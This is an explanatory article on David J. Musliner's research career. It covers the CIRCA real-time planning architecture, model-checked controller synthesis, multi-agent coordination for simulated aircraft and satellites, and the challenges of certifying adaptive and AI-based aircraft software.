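# David J. Musliner: a career from real-time AI to automated software repair

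## Michigan and Maryland, to 1995: planning under guaranteed deadlines

David J. Musliner is an American computer scientist who works on autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act without a human operator, and on ways to guarantee or check their behaviour. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1993, worked with researchers at the University of Maryland, had moved to Honeywell's research laboratories by 1995, and later joined the contract research firm Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT). His publications run from 1992 to 2026. The earliest concern robots that must react within fixed time limits. Later ones cover controllers that a computer both builds and checks, the certification of aircraft software that changes its own behaviour, and programs that find and repair software flaws.

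### Why planning and deadlines conflict

A planner is a program that works out which actions will reach a goal from a given situation. It searches by trying an action, predicting the result, trying another, and backing up when a sequence of actions fails. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take. In his doctoral thesis, *CIRCA* (1993), Musliner noted that the worst case may take several orders of magnitude longer than the average. Reserving enough computing time for the worst case would leave the computer idle most of the time, and a planner that also learns may have no upper limit on its running time.

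Robots and aircraft face hard real-time deadlines, which means that missing one counts as failure. Real-time engineers want proof that a system is fast enough for its surroundings, which is different from simply being fast. A database that answers in two seconds seems immediate to a person but is useless to a machine that needs the answer in milliseconds. To prove that a system is fast enough, engineers find the longest time each task can take and then show that some schedule finishes every task before its deadline. They take the list of tasks as given, but a planner has to produce it.

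Musliner had two supervisors, Kang Shin, who worked on real-time systems, and Edmund Durfee, who worked on AI. His thesis thanks Shin for "a tempered skepticism of AI".

Researchers had already tried several compromises. Reactive systems map sensor readings straight to actions without looking ahead, so they respond quickly, but their builders had no proof that they responded quickly enough. Any-time algorithms can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. They always meet the deadline, but the answer may be poor, and the time needed for a good one can be hard to predict. The thesis illustrates this with Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For e^x − 1, it needs 4 steps to reach a set precision from a starting guess of 1, and 23 from a guess of 20.

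Musliner's alternative was to have the planner reason about deadlines and leave a separate, much simpler program to meet them.

### The parts of CIRCA

The Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, or CIRCA, divides the work among three programs. The AI subsystem contains the planner and decides which reactions the machine needs. The scheduler fits those reactions into a repeating timetable. The real-time subsystem only runs the timetable, which includes slots for its messages to the AI subsystem. While the real-time subsystem runs one plan, the other two programs can prepare the next.

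*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995), which Musliner wrote while still a student, is the fullest published account. Its running example is a simulated Puma robot arm that should pack parts arriving on a conveyor belt into a box. Each part stays at the end of the belt until the next one pushes it off, and a fallen part counts as a failure because it might be fragile or explosive. When an emergency light comes on, the arm has 30 seconds to press a button.

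Catching every part and answering every alert are "control-level" goals, which CIRCA tries to guarantee. Filling the box is a "task-level" goal, which CIRCA pursues when time allows.

Each reaction is a test-action pair, which consists of a condition to check and an action to take if the condition holds. One pair in the paper checks whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The check takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5, and the pair must run at least once every 11.2 seconds. When the check fails, the real-time subsystem can use the time set aside for the action to run "best-effort" pairs, which carry no guarantee.

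### How the planner forestalls failure

The planner uses a model of the world, made of states and transitions, to work out which reactions are needed and how often. A state is a complete description of the relevant facts at one instant, for example that the light is off, the gripper is full and the arm is moving. Three kinds of transition lead from one state to another. Events, such as the light coming on, can happen at any moment. Temporal transitions, such as the arm finishing a movement, happen only after some minimum delay. Actions are transitions that the controller causes.

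A transition to failure is a modelled change, such as the expiry of the 30 seconds, that leads to catastrophe unless the controller acts in time. The planner prevents it by choosing an action that is certain to happen first.

Certainty here depends on the worst possible timing. Suppose the light comes on an instant after the relevant pair has made its check. The pair misses the change, and nothing happens until its next turn. The longest possible wait is therefore one full period plus the time the pair takes to run. If P is the period, C the worst-case running time and D the shortest time in which failure can occur, the condition is:

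P + C < D

For the box-packing pair, P is 11.2 seconds and C is 2.7 seconds, so the part is in the box at most 13.9 seconds after the gripper has it.

Often one action is not enough. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must halt, put the part on the table and then press the button, all within 30 seconds. The periods and running times of the three pairs must therefore add up to less than 30 seconds. In the thesis the halting pair takes 0.2 seconds. If the other two take 3.0 and 3.7 seconds (invented figures), the running times total 6.9 seconds. That leaves 23.1 seconds for the three periods, or 7.7 seconds each if the planner divides them evenly. Running the three pairs in a loop takes 6.9 seconds, so each can run every 7.7 seconds and the plan works. Adding the box-packing pair, which needs 2.7 seconds in every 11.2, would raise the total to about 114 per cent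 of the available time. The planner would then have to divide the 23.1 seconds differently or find another plan.

Dividing the slack in proportion to running time can produce an impossible schedule. Musliner and colleagues give the example of two pairs that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and share a limit of 500. The proportional rule gives the short pair a period of 35 milliseconds, which is impossible because the long pair alone occupies the processor for 100. Their corrected rule first gives every pair a period at least as long as the longest running time. The periods become 117 and 272 milliseconds, and simply alternating the pairs satisfies both.

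The planner builds its model and its plan together. It starts from the initial states, works out every event and temporal transition that could follow, and chooses an action wherever one is needed to prevent failure. Each choice makes some later states impossible, so the planner never has to examine them. If it reaches a state where no action is quick enough, it backs up and changes an earlier choice. One version of the robot problem has more than 5,100 possible states. The planner examined 330 of them, and under the finished plan only 158 could occur.

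This resembles model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a formal model for any that break a stated property. Here, the property is that no path leads to failure. A model checker ordinarily checks a finished design, whereas CIRCA's planner designs the controller during the search.

Before scheduling, the AI subsystem removes unnecessary checks. The planner had assigned the button-pressing action to four states, each described by eleven features. Checking that the light was on and the gripper was free was enough to distinguish those states from the others that could occur. The scheduler then simulates running the pairs of checks and actions, always picking the pair with the nearest deadline, and looks for a loop in the result that can be repeated forever.

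A successful plan keeps the world within a set of safe states that neither events nor the passage of time can make it leave. The real-time subsystem can therefore run the plan indefinitely, which gives the AI subsystem unlimited time to produce the next one. For instance, when a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the arm puts it on the table and carries on while the AI subsystem works out how to pack it.

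### When parts arrive too fast

The table also helps when parts arrive faster than the arm can pack them. In an invented example, a part arrives every 10 seconds, packing it takes 14, and putting it on the table takes 6. An arm that packs every part falls 4 seconds further behind each time. It reaches the second and third parts in time, but it is still busy when the fifth arrives and pushes the fourth off the belt. An arm that puts every part on the table keeps up. The box stays empty, but filling it was only a task-level goal. The plan must also be able to stop the belt if the table fills up.

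The abstract of Musliner's *CIRCA* gives this stacking as its example of a principled change made to keep the system safe. The arm also did this in the simulations. At the highest arrival rates, it never started towards the box and only moved parts from belt to table as quickly as it could.

Sometimes no set of guaranteed reactions fits the timetable. The scheduler then reports failure and the planner looks for a different set. If that also fails, the system has to compromise, and Musliner tested several ways of doing so.

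The AI subsystem can drop an event from the model. Leaving out the emergency light let the plan handle a part every 27 seconds instead of every 33, but the arm no longer checked the light. The subsystem can also switch to a faster method. A coarse placement movement took 2.5 seconds instead of the 4 needed for a fine one, but coarse placement needs clearance around each part. Over 100 trials, it fitted an average of 26 parts into the box, compared with 45 for fine placement. Finally, the subsystem can slow the belt, which changes the deadline.

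Musliner removed a transition to failure, the rule that a falling part counts as failure, which turned picking up parts from the belt into a best-effort reaction. He expected the arm to drop more parts as the belt sped up, but it sometimes dropped many even at low speeds. Nothing in the planner now favoured a part on the belt over one already on the table. The arm would pick up a part from the table, put it back when an alert came, press the button and return to the same part, while new arrivals fell. Giving priority to the belt fixed this. The deleted rule had also influenced which parts the arm picked up, so the effect of relaxing a guarantee was hard to foresee even in a small simulated world.

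The prototype could detect that it was overcommitted and work out the consequences of a given concession, but a person had to decide which concession to make.

### What the guarantee covers

CIRCA guarantees that the scheduled reactions will happen in time to prevent every modelled failure. This holds only if the model includes every event that matters, its minimum delays and maximum running times are correct, and the actions work. The guarantee does not cover the planner's own speed, task-level goals, or anything outside the model.

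Musliner and colleagues say that the system's guarantees are "only as good as its environment model". They defend such guarantees by analogy with an error-correcting code, which repairs only the kinds of error its designers foresaw but is still better than sending data unprotected. This argument shows that a conditional guarantee is better than none, but not how often the condition holds. The experiments were poorly suited to measuring that, because they used simulated sensors that Musliner himself calls unrealistically reliable in his thesis.

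One problem is that conditions can change between a check and the action that follows. For example, a controller might confirm that a building is empty and then set off demolition charges, but someone could walk in after the check. The paper's solution is to place the sensors in a ring several metres from the building, so that a clear reading means nobody can reach it for the next few seconds. In the prototype, the human designer still had to spot such cases.

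The prototype also ran under Unix, an operating system that may interrupt any program. In one timing test, a small graphics routine normally took about 5 milliseconds, or 12 when it had to redraw, but some runs took well over 15 because of disk activity and other interruptions. So although the plans provably met their deadlines in the model, the computer running them could not guarantee that they would.

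### The Maryland connection

By the time of the 1995 paper, Musliner and colleagues were pursuing a remedy in MARUTI, an operating system that accepts a task only if it can guarantee the task's deadline. James Hendler and Ashok Agrawala, of the University of Maryland, were combining MARUTI with Dynamic Reaction, a system in which small monitoring processes watch particular features of the world and trigger responses. The combination could give guarantees much like CIRCA's, but it did not work out its own timing requirements and could not revise them when the computer was overloaded. Hendler and Agrawala had said they wanted the system to derive those requirements itself, as CIRCA's planner did. Dynamic Reaction handled fast and slow reasoning within one scheme. The 1995 paper accepts that this is desirable but objects that it becomes unclear which reactions need a guarantee.

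In 1993 Maryland also issued a technical report, *Circa*, with the same title and abstract as the thesis. In 1995 Musliner, Hendler, Agrawala, Durfee and two other researchers published a survey in the magazine *Computer*, "The Challenges of Real-Time AI", which distinguished the meanings researchers gave to "real-time AI".

Musliner had already drawn up a classification of this kind in his thesis. Some researchers put AI methods inside a real-time system and forced them to meet deadlines. Others added fast reactions to an AI system. A few, including Musliner, ran the two side by side. These differences affect what a system can guarantee. The Procedural Reasoning System, an AI program on which part of CIRCA was based, was guaranteed to notice every event within a fixed time, but not to respond within a fixed time, because new events might keep interrupting the response.

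### Atkins and the aircraft that cannot stop

CIRCA's division of labour depends on the system being able to wait safely. A robot arm can stack parts and a wheeled robot can halt, but an aircraft in flight burns fuel and has to come down somewhere. Ella Atkins's Michigan thesis, *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight* (Atkins, 1999), starts from this objection. Atkins had "inherited" CIRCA from Musliner, and Durfee and Shin supervised her too. She also objected that the original system failed when no plan would fit the timetable. That is a little harsh, given the concessions Musliner had tested, but she was right that a person had to choose among them.

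Her version, CIRCA-II, attaches probabilities to transitions, so the planner can accept a small risk when it cannot remove it. In one example, an aircraft has drifted too low and must climb. If the climb is certain to happen within 5 time steps, the chance of a crash is zero. Allowing 7 steps raises that chance to about 3 per cent, and allowing 10 raises it to about 19 per cent but halves the computing time the reaction needs. The planner can also ignore very unlikely states, which was not possible in Musliner's worst-case model.

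An aircraft may then enter a state for which it has no plan. To handle this, Atkins added checks for important unplanned states to each plan and stored contingency plans that the system can retrieve within a guaranteed time. A contingency plan might put the aircraft into a holding pattern, which does not achieve the mission but gives the planner time to find another airport.

This partly addresses the problem of events outside the model. Atkins cites the airliner near Sioux City, Iowa, whose engine broke apart and cut every hydraulic line, a failure that nobody had thought worth planning for. But CIRCA-II still needs a model of every event that leads quickly to catastrophe. The evidence was also preliminary. Atkins ran the system on an F-16 flight simulator, but she compared the new probability model with the original CIRCA only qualitatively, and test flights of the university's own unmanned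 aircraft were still some months off. She had also taken part in a joint demonstration with Honeywell, where Musliner and his new colleagues were taking CIRCA in another direction, towards building and checking controllers automatically.

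## Honeywell, from about 1995: controllers built and checked by machine

At Honeywell, Musliner belonged to the Automated Reasoning Group in Minneapolis. Papers from 1997 list Robert Goldman, Kurt Krebsbach and Mark Boddy as members, and Michael Pelican was listed by October 1998. With money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, they rebuilt CIRCA's planner, added a separate check on its timing, and extended the system to teams of uncrewed aircraft.

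The planner needed rebuilding because it examined every state the world could reach under its plan. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description can double the number of states, so large problems quickly become impractical. One of the largest robot-arm problems took 222 seconds to plan.

### Adding detail only where it matters

Goldman, Musliner and colleagues (1997), in *Dynamic Abstraction Planning*, cut this time by leaving facts out of the model until the planner needs them. One example is the emergency light, which gives the arm 30 seconds to press a button. The planner starts with every situation other than failure lumped into a single state. It then splits that state by whether the light is on, which gives three states: light off, light on, and failure. The light-on state can still lead to failure. Pressing the button would prevent that, but only if the gripper is empty, so the planner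 splits the light-on state into one with an empty gripper and one with a full gripper. It assigns the button press to the state with the empty gripper. For the state with the full gripper, it either finds another action or changes the plan so that the state cannot arise. It doesn't split the light-off state, because the gripper has not mattered there so far.

Leaving out facts could easily make a plan unsafe, so the planner counts a dangerous event if it is possible in any of the detailed situations that a state covers, but counts an action as a remedy only if it is possible in all of them. Missing detail can make the planner too cautious, in which case it adds detail, but cannot make it overlook a modelled danger. Earlier planners had mostly used a simplified plan as a guide to a detailed one, whereas this planner's simplified plan can run as it stands.

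The new planner took 1.13 seconds on the problem that had taken 222. It examined 89 states instead of 826, and it described the conditions for pressing the button with 3 states instead of 54. On a test problem with only one feature, there was no detail to leave out, and both planners examined seven states. The comparison is approximate because the prototype did not yet work out all the timing requirements. Skipping that work may account for some of the nearly 200-fold gain in speed, so the reduction in states is probably a better measure of what abstraction achieved.

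Musliner, Boddy and colleagues (1997) explain in *The Link Between Distributed Planning and Abstraction* that the method grew out of Distributed CIRCA, a DARPA project on cooperating machines. No machine in a team has all the information that the others have. If a plan depends on only some of the facts, the machines need to send each other only those.

### Checking the timing

Time was harder to simplify, because the time left in a given state depends on how the arm got there. The 30 seconds start when the light comes on and keep running while the arm halts and puts down a part. In *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution*, Goldman, Musliner and colleagues (1997) used a planner with time limits that would hold for any route. A year later, in *Issues in Distributed Planning for Real-Time Control*, Musliner, Krebsbach and colleagues (1998) acknowledged that their timing code was rejecting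 a fairly large class of safe plans.

Their remedy was to use timed automata, which are sets of states and transitions with clocks attached. All the clocks advance at the same rate, some transitions reset a clock to zero, and conditions on the clocks determine when each transition can happen. For the emergency light, a clock starts at zero when the light comes on, and the transition to failure becomes possible when the clock reaches 30. CIRCA's models were close enough to this form that a program could translate them, giving each temporal transition its own clock. The group passed the result to KRONOS, an existing model checker, which searched for any path to failure. In preliminary tests, the combined system accepted the kind of safe plan that the old code had rejected.

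The planner itself still left clocks out of its states. With five processes that each take up to ten units of time, including them could have multiplied the number of states by 100,000. The real-time subsystem also had no clock, so it could not have run a plan that called for one action at exactly ten seconds and another at any other time.

By 2004 the group was running a special-purpose model checker throughout the construction of a controller. *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 2004) describes the procedure. The planner picks a reachable state, decides which uncontrolled changes it must prevent there, and chooses an action or decides to do nothing. The checker then tests the unfinished controller. It treats any state the planner has not yet dealt with as safe, so any path to failure must come from decisions already made. Once the planner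 has dealt with every reachable state, the check covers the whole controller.

The path to failure also shows which decision to undo. Suppose the planner has chosen actions for states 1, 2 and 3, and has allowed an uncontrolled change from state 1 to state 4, which leads to failure too quickly for any action to prevent it. An ordinary search would first try alternatives for state 3, its latest decision, and then for state 2, although neither state has anything to do with the problem. The checker's trace runs from state 1 to state 4 to failure, so the planner can go straight back to state 1 and prevent the change. Goldman and colleagues proved that skipping decisions in this way never causes the planner to miss a safe plan, provided the checker is correct.

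They first tried the method on problems designed to mislead the planner. In one, the planner's rule of thumb steered it toward a goal it could not reach safely. As the path to that goal grew to eight steps, the ordinary search's running time grew exponentially, while the new search's grew only linearly. The group's regular suite of 23 problems, some from real tasks, is a fairer test. The new search did much better on the medium and large problems in the suite and was not measurably slower on the others. The Cassini problem below is about when the spacecraft should warm up a backup system before a critical part of its mission.

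| Problem | Undoing the latest decision | Following the failure trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cassini spacecraft | 143 steps back, 1.5 seconds | 58 steps back, 0.9 seconds |
| Large robot-arm problem | 235 steps back, no plan after 20 minutes | 93 steps back, 4.9 seconds |
| Robot-arm problem with no safe plan | 90 steps back, about 0.5 seconds | 6 steps back, 0.085 seconds |

Each check still repeated much of the work of the one before. Musliner, Pelican and Goldman (2006) kept information from one check to the next, which cut the time to build a controller by up to 97 per cent.

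### Teams of aircraft

The version for teams, MASA-CIRCA (Multi-Agent Self-Adaptive CIRCA), gives each aircraft its own copy of the architecture and adds a mission planner. A mission has phases, such as flying in, attacking and flying out, and each phase needs its own controller. The mission planners divide the work by auction. One aircraft announces a threat or goal, all the aircraft bid for it, and the highest bidder has to build a controller for it.

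Musliner and Krebsbach's *Multi-Agent Mission Coordination via Negotiation* demonstrated this in 2001 with five simulated F-16 fighters. One had to destroy a ground target and defend the team against heat-seeking missiles on the way out. The designers put a radar-guided missile site on the route but left it out of the aircraft's models, so no controller checked for it, and a missile from the site destroyed that fighter. Within three seconds, two of the others had taken over its tasks and built new controllers. The team then attacked the target and flew out without further losses.

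The lost fighter shows how a guarantee that covers only modelled events works in practice. The team recovered, but the designers had simplified the problem by fixing the bids in advance instead of having each aircraft work out what it could handle. The negotiation also had no guaranteed time limit.

A more difficult problem arises when no single machine can respond to an event alone. *Building Coordinated Real-Time Control Plans* (Musliner, Pelican and Krebsbach, 2002) gives the example of two satellites. One has a wide-angle infrared sensor that can spot an event on the ground, and the other has a high-resolution camera. The event may last only 500 milliseconds, and the camera needs up to 300 milliseconds to capture it, so a satellite with both instruments would have to check at least every 200 milliseconds.

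Two satellites have to divide the 500 milliseconds between them. In the paper's example, the camera satellite is guaranteed to finish its observation within 400 milliseconds of a message arriving. The observation takes 300, so the satellite must check for messages at least every 100. The infrared satellite has the remaining 100 milliseconds to detect the event and send the message. Sending takes 10, so it must check for the event at least every 90. These intervals leave out the time the checks take. Both satellites have to check about twice as often as the single satellite would.

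Neither controller-building program represents the satellites as a team. The infrared satellite's mission planner adds an invented process to the model, in which sending a message removes the threat 250 to 400 milliseconds later. The camera satellite's model contains an invented event, the arrival of a message, followed by a deadline of 400 milliseconds. Each program can then solve its half as an ordinary CIRCA problem. The joint guarantee holds only if both satellites perform their assigned actions and the message arrives in time.

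These problems grow quickly. Adding a requirement to keep the camera aligned raised the number of safe states the camera satellite could reach from two to ten. A person still had to split the task between the satellites, and the researchers had no general method for dividing the available time.

### Choosing what to plan next

An aircraft that builds controllers in flight may not have time to build a good one for every phase. It can make a problem easier, for example by planning to evade two missile sites instead of destroying them, but it still has to decide which phase to work on next. The group called this choice deliberation scheduling, a form of meta-control, which means deciding which reasoning task a system should spend its limited time on.

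*Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) compares three such strategies. The group had already measured how likely the controller-building program was to finish within a given time, for different numbers of threats and goals. The mission planner could use these measurements to estimate how much each planning task would add to the mission's expected value.

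Three simulated aircraft flew the same mission, each with a different strategy. Reaching the second phase was worth 20 points and each later phase 4, while destroying either of two targets was worth 200. The aircraft took off in less than a second, as soon as they had a plan for take-off, and did the rest of their planning in the air, without enough time to plan for everything. They had to consider three kinds of missile in each later phase, although only one kind attacked, once on the way in and once near the first target.

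The first aircraft always chose the problem that it expected to solve fastest. It survived both missiles but scored little, because it had no plan for destroying either target when it reached the relevant phase. It sometimes replaced a plan that included destroying a target with a less valuable plan, because it compared plans only by how long they took to make.

The second aircraft chose whichever task would add the most expected value. It survived the first missile, but the second shot it down. It had spent its time planning how to destroy the target in the final phase, even though it could have prepared for both the missile and the target.

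The third aircraft used the same estimates but gave less weight to benefits further in the future. Suppose one task would add 60 points in 200 seconds and another would add 40 points in 60 seconds (invented figures). If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.5 per cent, the first is worth about 22 points now and the second about 30, so the aircraft plans for the nearer phase first. In the simulation, this aircraft defeated both missiles, destroyed both targets and earned the highest possible score.

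All three aircraft built their controllers with the same program, so the difference came from the order in which they used it. The experiment does not show how much discounting helps in general, because it was a single mission that the authors designed to bring out such differences. In their earlier work on a simplified mathematical model, however, a discounted strategy also performed well with little computation.

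By 2003 Musliner was also working on computer security. His page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists a demonstration that year of CIRCADIA, a system for "active adaptive defense". He and Vu Ha also published a paper that year on trade-offs between safety and performance in internet security. Musliner later combined security with meta-control in FUZZBUSTER, a system for finding and repairing software flaws.

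### From guarantees to probabilities

In February 2005 DARPA began COORDINATORs, a programme to help teams of people, such as firefighters or soldiers, adjust their work to each other when circumstances change. Honeywell led one of three research teams. Musliner and John Phelps described its plans in an abstract in Clement's *Workshop on Multiagent Planning and Scheduling* (2005).

Honeywell had already tested a prototype on volunteers, who had to deal with several emergencies at an imaginary oil refinery. They used walkie-talkies in the first exercise. In the second they also had handheld computers, which showed them tasks assigned by a central scheduler. The teams did markedly better with the computers, although the second exercise ran almost twice as fast. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the organisers had people swap roles to reduce this effect. The new programme aimed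 to do without the central scheduler, which was harder.

The group modelled each person's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each outcome, and rewards. A solution, or policy, gives the best action for every state. Each state recorded the time, the tasks attempted so far and how they turned out. Even one person's problem usually had too many states to list, so the program explored the most promising futures first. In slides dated 2 May 2007, titled *Coordination of Highly Contingent Plans*, Musliner, Durfee and colleagues reported that this produced nearly optimal policies on a number of examples, roughly a hundred times faster than a full search.

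CIRCA could run a safe plan for as long as it needed to prepare the next one, but the new program had to stop planning and act when the first task was due. If events went beyond the futures it had explored, it fell back on a simple greedy rule. The slides also reject CIRCA's central aim for this kind of problem: "Enforcing a 'guarantee' is frequently the wrong thing to do". A small chance of failure can be worth accepting if the average result is better.

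A 2008 workshop paper by Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, *Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans*, illustrates this with two agents. Agent A can choose a task that is certain to earn 100 points, or one that has an 80 per cent chance of earning 1. Agent B can also earn a certain 100. But if A has succeeded at the 1-point task, B can instead try a task with an 80 per cent chance of earning 10,000. If each agent considers only its own task, both take the 100 and the team earns 200. If A commits to the 1-point task to help B, the team's expected score is 6,400.8. If B also finds out whether A succeeded before choosing, this rises to 6,420.8, because B can take the certain 100 when A fails.

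The program adds a large reward to A's model for keeping such a commitment and a penalty for breaking it. It also adds a stand-in for A's task to B's model, including the chance that the task fails. The agents settle on commitments by exchanging proposals, making rough plans and revising the proposals. This does not always find the best arrangement. If both agents in the example start with no commitment, neither gains by changing alone, and the team stays at 200. In the DARPA programme the agents began with existing schedules, which were usually a better starting point. The group used these methods on problems with nearly 100 agents.

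In 2008 Musliner, Pelican, Goldman, Krebsbach and Durfee also published a retrospective on CIRCA. They credited formal verification and automatic abstraction with making the planner more rigorous and efficient, and they listed guarantees that span several agents among the results. They wrote that the limitations of full guarantees had become clear over time and had led them to probabilistic versions of the problem. Atkins had taken CIRCA in the same direction at Michigan in the 1990s.

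By then most of the group had left Honeywell, though they continued to write together. Krebsbach was at Lawrence University by October 2002, Goldman at SIFT by June 2003 and Boddy at Adventium Labs by June 2005. Musliner is listed at Honeywell on papers from June 2003, June 2004 and June 2005, and on the slides of May 2007. The 2008 workshop paper, still part of the COORDINATORs programme, lists Musliner at SIFT, so Musliner moved between May 2007 and that workshop.

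## SIFT: verified plans and the certification of adaptive aircraft software

Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) is a small contract research company founded in 1999. In a slide about its work, the company reports a staff of about 45 after more than 23 years in business. It lists computer security, AI, linguistics and social science among its fields, and DARPA, NASA, the US Navy and the National Institutes of Health among its sponsors. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican all came to SIFT after working at Honeywell, and together they returned to the CIRCA question of how a program can prove that its own plans are safe.

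### Plans for a world that changes continuously

The Honeywell model checker tracked time with clocks, but it had no equations for speed, fuel or height. It could also repeat nearly identical work. In an invented example, a controller checks a sensor every 10 milliseconds to guard against a danger that takes 30 seconds to develop. A model checker that follows every sensor check has to work through 3,000 of them, which differ only in their clock readings.

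In 2014, Musliner and colleagues applied loop acceleration to generated plans. This method calculates the effect of many passes through a loop in one step. If the calculation is exact, the checker produces the same result as it would by following each pass. The method saves time and memory without strengthening the guarantee.

*SMT-Based Nonlinear PDDL+ Planning*, which Daniel Bryce, Sicun Gao, Musliner and Goldman presented at the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described a different kind of program, needed to handle continuous change. PDDL+ is a language for planning problems in which quantities keep changing between actions. Nearly all planners for it assumed that these quantities change at constant rates, which is often wrong. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared for 30 seconds reaches 60 metres per second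 if nothing resists it. If air resistance grows with the square of its speed and limits it to 50, it reaches only about 42, so a plan that relied on it reaching 60 would fail.

Bryce and colleagues turned the planning problem into a set of constraints. Some describe which actions are possible at each step, and others describe how speed or fuel changes between steps. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all of them, and those values are the plan. The researchers also gave the solver planning-specific rules of thumb about which values to try first.

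The solver, dReal, allows a small numerical error because no general method can solve such equations exactly. If it finds no solution, none exists, but if it finds one, it guarantees only that a solution exists once the constraints are loosened by that error, so a plan that appears to clear an obstacle by a millimetre might hit it.

The inequality helps in checking safety. The user asks the solver to find a way for the plan to fail, and an answer of "no solution" proves that the plan cannot fail within the number of steps examined.

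Goldman, Bryce, Pelican, Musliner and Kyungmin Bae combined these methods in 2016 in Hy-CIRCA, an architecture for "correct-by-construction" planning and control. The SHOP2 planner first breaks the mission into steps. For each step, CIRCA's controller-building program then produces reactions that allow for disturbances, and dReal checks the result against the equations of motion. This division of work lets most of the search avoid the hardest mathematics. As with the original CIRCA, the proof covers only what is in the model.

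### Rules written for fixed software

An aircraft maker that wants to use such software also has to satisfy a regulator. In March 2015 NASA published *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study by two researchers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and three at SIFT. It surveys the adaptive and intelligent algorithms that civil aircraft might use and the obstacles to certifying each approach. The report credits Musliner, Joseph Mueller and Eric Engstrom of SIFT with the material on intelligent and adaptive control, and Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins with the material on certification challenges.

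The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. As *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains, a safety assessment first gives each piece of software a level from A to E. Failure of level A software would be catastrophic, while failure of level E software would not affect safety. The level determines how rigorous the developers' evidence must be. Developers must meet a list of objectives and document that they have done so.

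Developers must also trace the software's behavior to written requirements and test it against them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also examine abnormal conditions, including equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

All this assumes that developers can specify a system's correct behaviour completely and verify it before the system operates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues identify this assumption as the source of the difficulty. Musliner's systems conflict with it because a CIRCA aircraft builds new controllers in flight, and nobody can test them all before take-off. The system verifies each controller before using it, but a regulator would have to accept a proof about the controller-building program and its checker in place of tests on the controllers.

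### Adaptive control and AI

The NASA report separates adaptive control algorithms from AI algorithms. Adaptive control adjusts the numbers in a control law, the formula that turns sensor readings into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. One common method, model reference adaptive control, compares the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. Another method estimates the aircraft's current behavior and recalculates the control law from that estimate.

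Aircraft already use gain scheduling, which Jacklin (2008) counted as partial adaptation in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. A gain is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Engineers calculate gains for different flight conditions in advance, and the controller switches between them. Jacklin wrote that controllers that learn in flight had not reached commercial use after five decades of research, and he blamed the certification process.

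Gain scheduling fits the rules because engineers can test every entry in the table. A learning controller is harder to test because its gain depends on what has happened earlier in the flight. A simplified example with invented figures shows why this matters. Let b be the effectiveness of the tail surface that controls pitch, k the gain, and τ the delay before a correction takes effect. In the simplest model of such a controller, errors die away only if:

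b × k × τ < π/2, or about 1.57

If the product is larger, each correction arrives so late and is so strong that it makes the next error bigger. Suppose the delay is half a second and ice halves the tail's effectiveness. The controller learns to compensate by doubling its gain. When the ice comes off, the gain is still doubled, so each correction is twice as strong as it was before the ice formed.

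| Situation | b | k | b × k × τ | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tail, original gain | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | Die away |
| Iced tail, learned gain | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | Die away |
| Ice gone, learned gain still in use | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | Grow |
| Ice gone, gain limited to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Die away |

The controller passes a test with a clean tail and a test with an iced one. It becomes dangerous only if the ice comes off and the controller doesn't relearn quickly enough. Two aircraft could be flying at the same speed and height with the same sensor readings, but only one would be safe because the other had flown through ice ten minutes earlier.

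Limiting the gain to 3 solves the problem, and engineers can check that limit before take-off. However, with this limit the controller can recover only three-quarters of its normal response on an iced tail, which loses part of the benefit of adapting. The proof holds only if the delay never exceeds half a second and the tail is never more effective than it is in the model.

Neural networks, one type of AI algorithm, raise a further difficulty. They compute their outputs from large sets of numbers learned from examples, and few of those numbers have a meaning that an engineer could compare with a requirement. An adaptive control law may have only a few changing numbers, each with a physical interpretation. This makes it easier to set limits such as the one on the gain, although proving that a limit is sufficient can still be hard.

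### Four obstacles

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of ways to check safety-critical machine learning, summarises the NASA report's challenges under four headings. The first, and the hardest according to the report, is comprehensive requirements. Current standards call for requirements that completely describe what the software does, so the requirements for a controller meant to cope with unforeseen damage would have to describe the right response to damage nobody has foreseen.

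The second is verifiable requirements. Testers need to know in advance what counts as a pass, which may be hard to define for a system that learns. They also measure code coverage, which is how much of the program's code their tests have run. This works for conventional software, where different behaviour usually comes from different branches of code. A neural network can run the same few lines of arithmetic for every input, so a single test might cover all of them and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. Borg and colleagues report that it is unclear how to apply code coverage to AI algorithms.

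Documentation is the third obstacle. Few developers of adaptive algorithms had certification in mind, and scattered open-source communities wrote many of the AI programs, so it is difficult to reconstruct the design records and the links from each requirement to the code afterwards. The obstacle is due more to cost and habit than to principle, since a company could rewrite the software with proper records, though that would not settle what the requirements should be.

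The last is transparent design. Regulators expect a design they can follow and a conventional implementation, but new adaptive algorithms make systems more complex. Adaptive systems are also often non-deterministic. The same input can produce different outputs, which makes it harder to show that the systems do nothing unintended.

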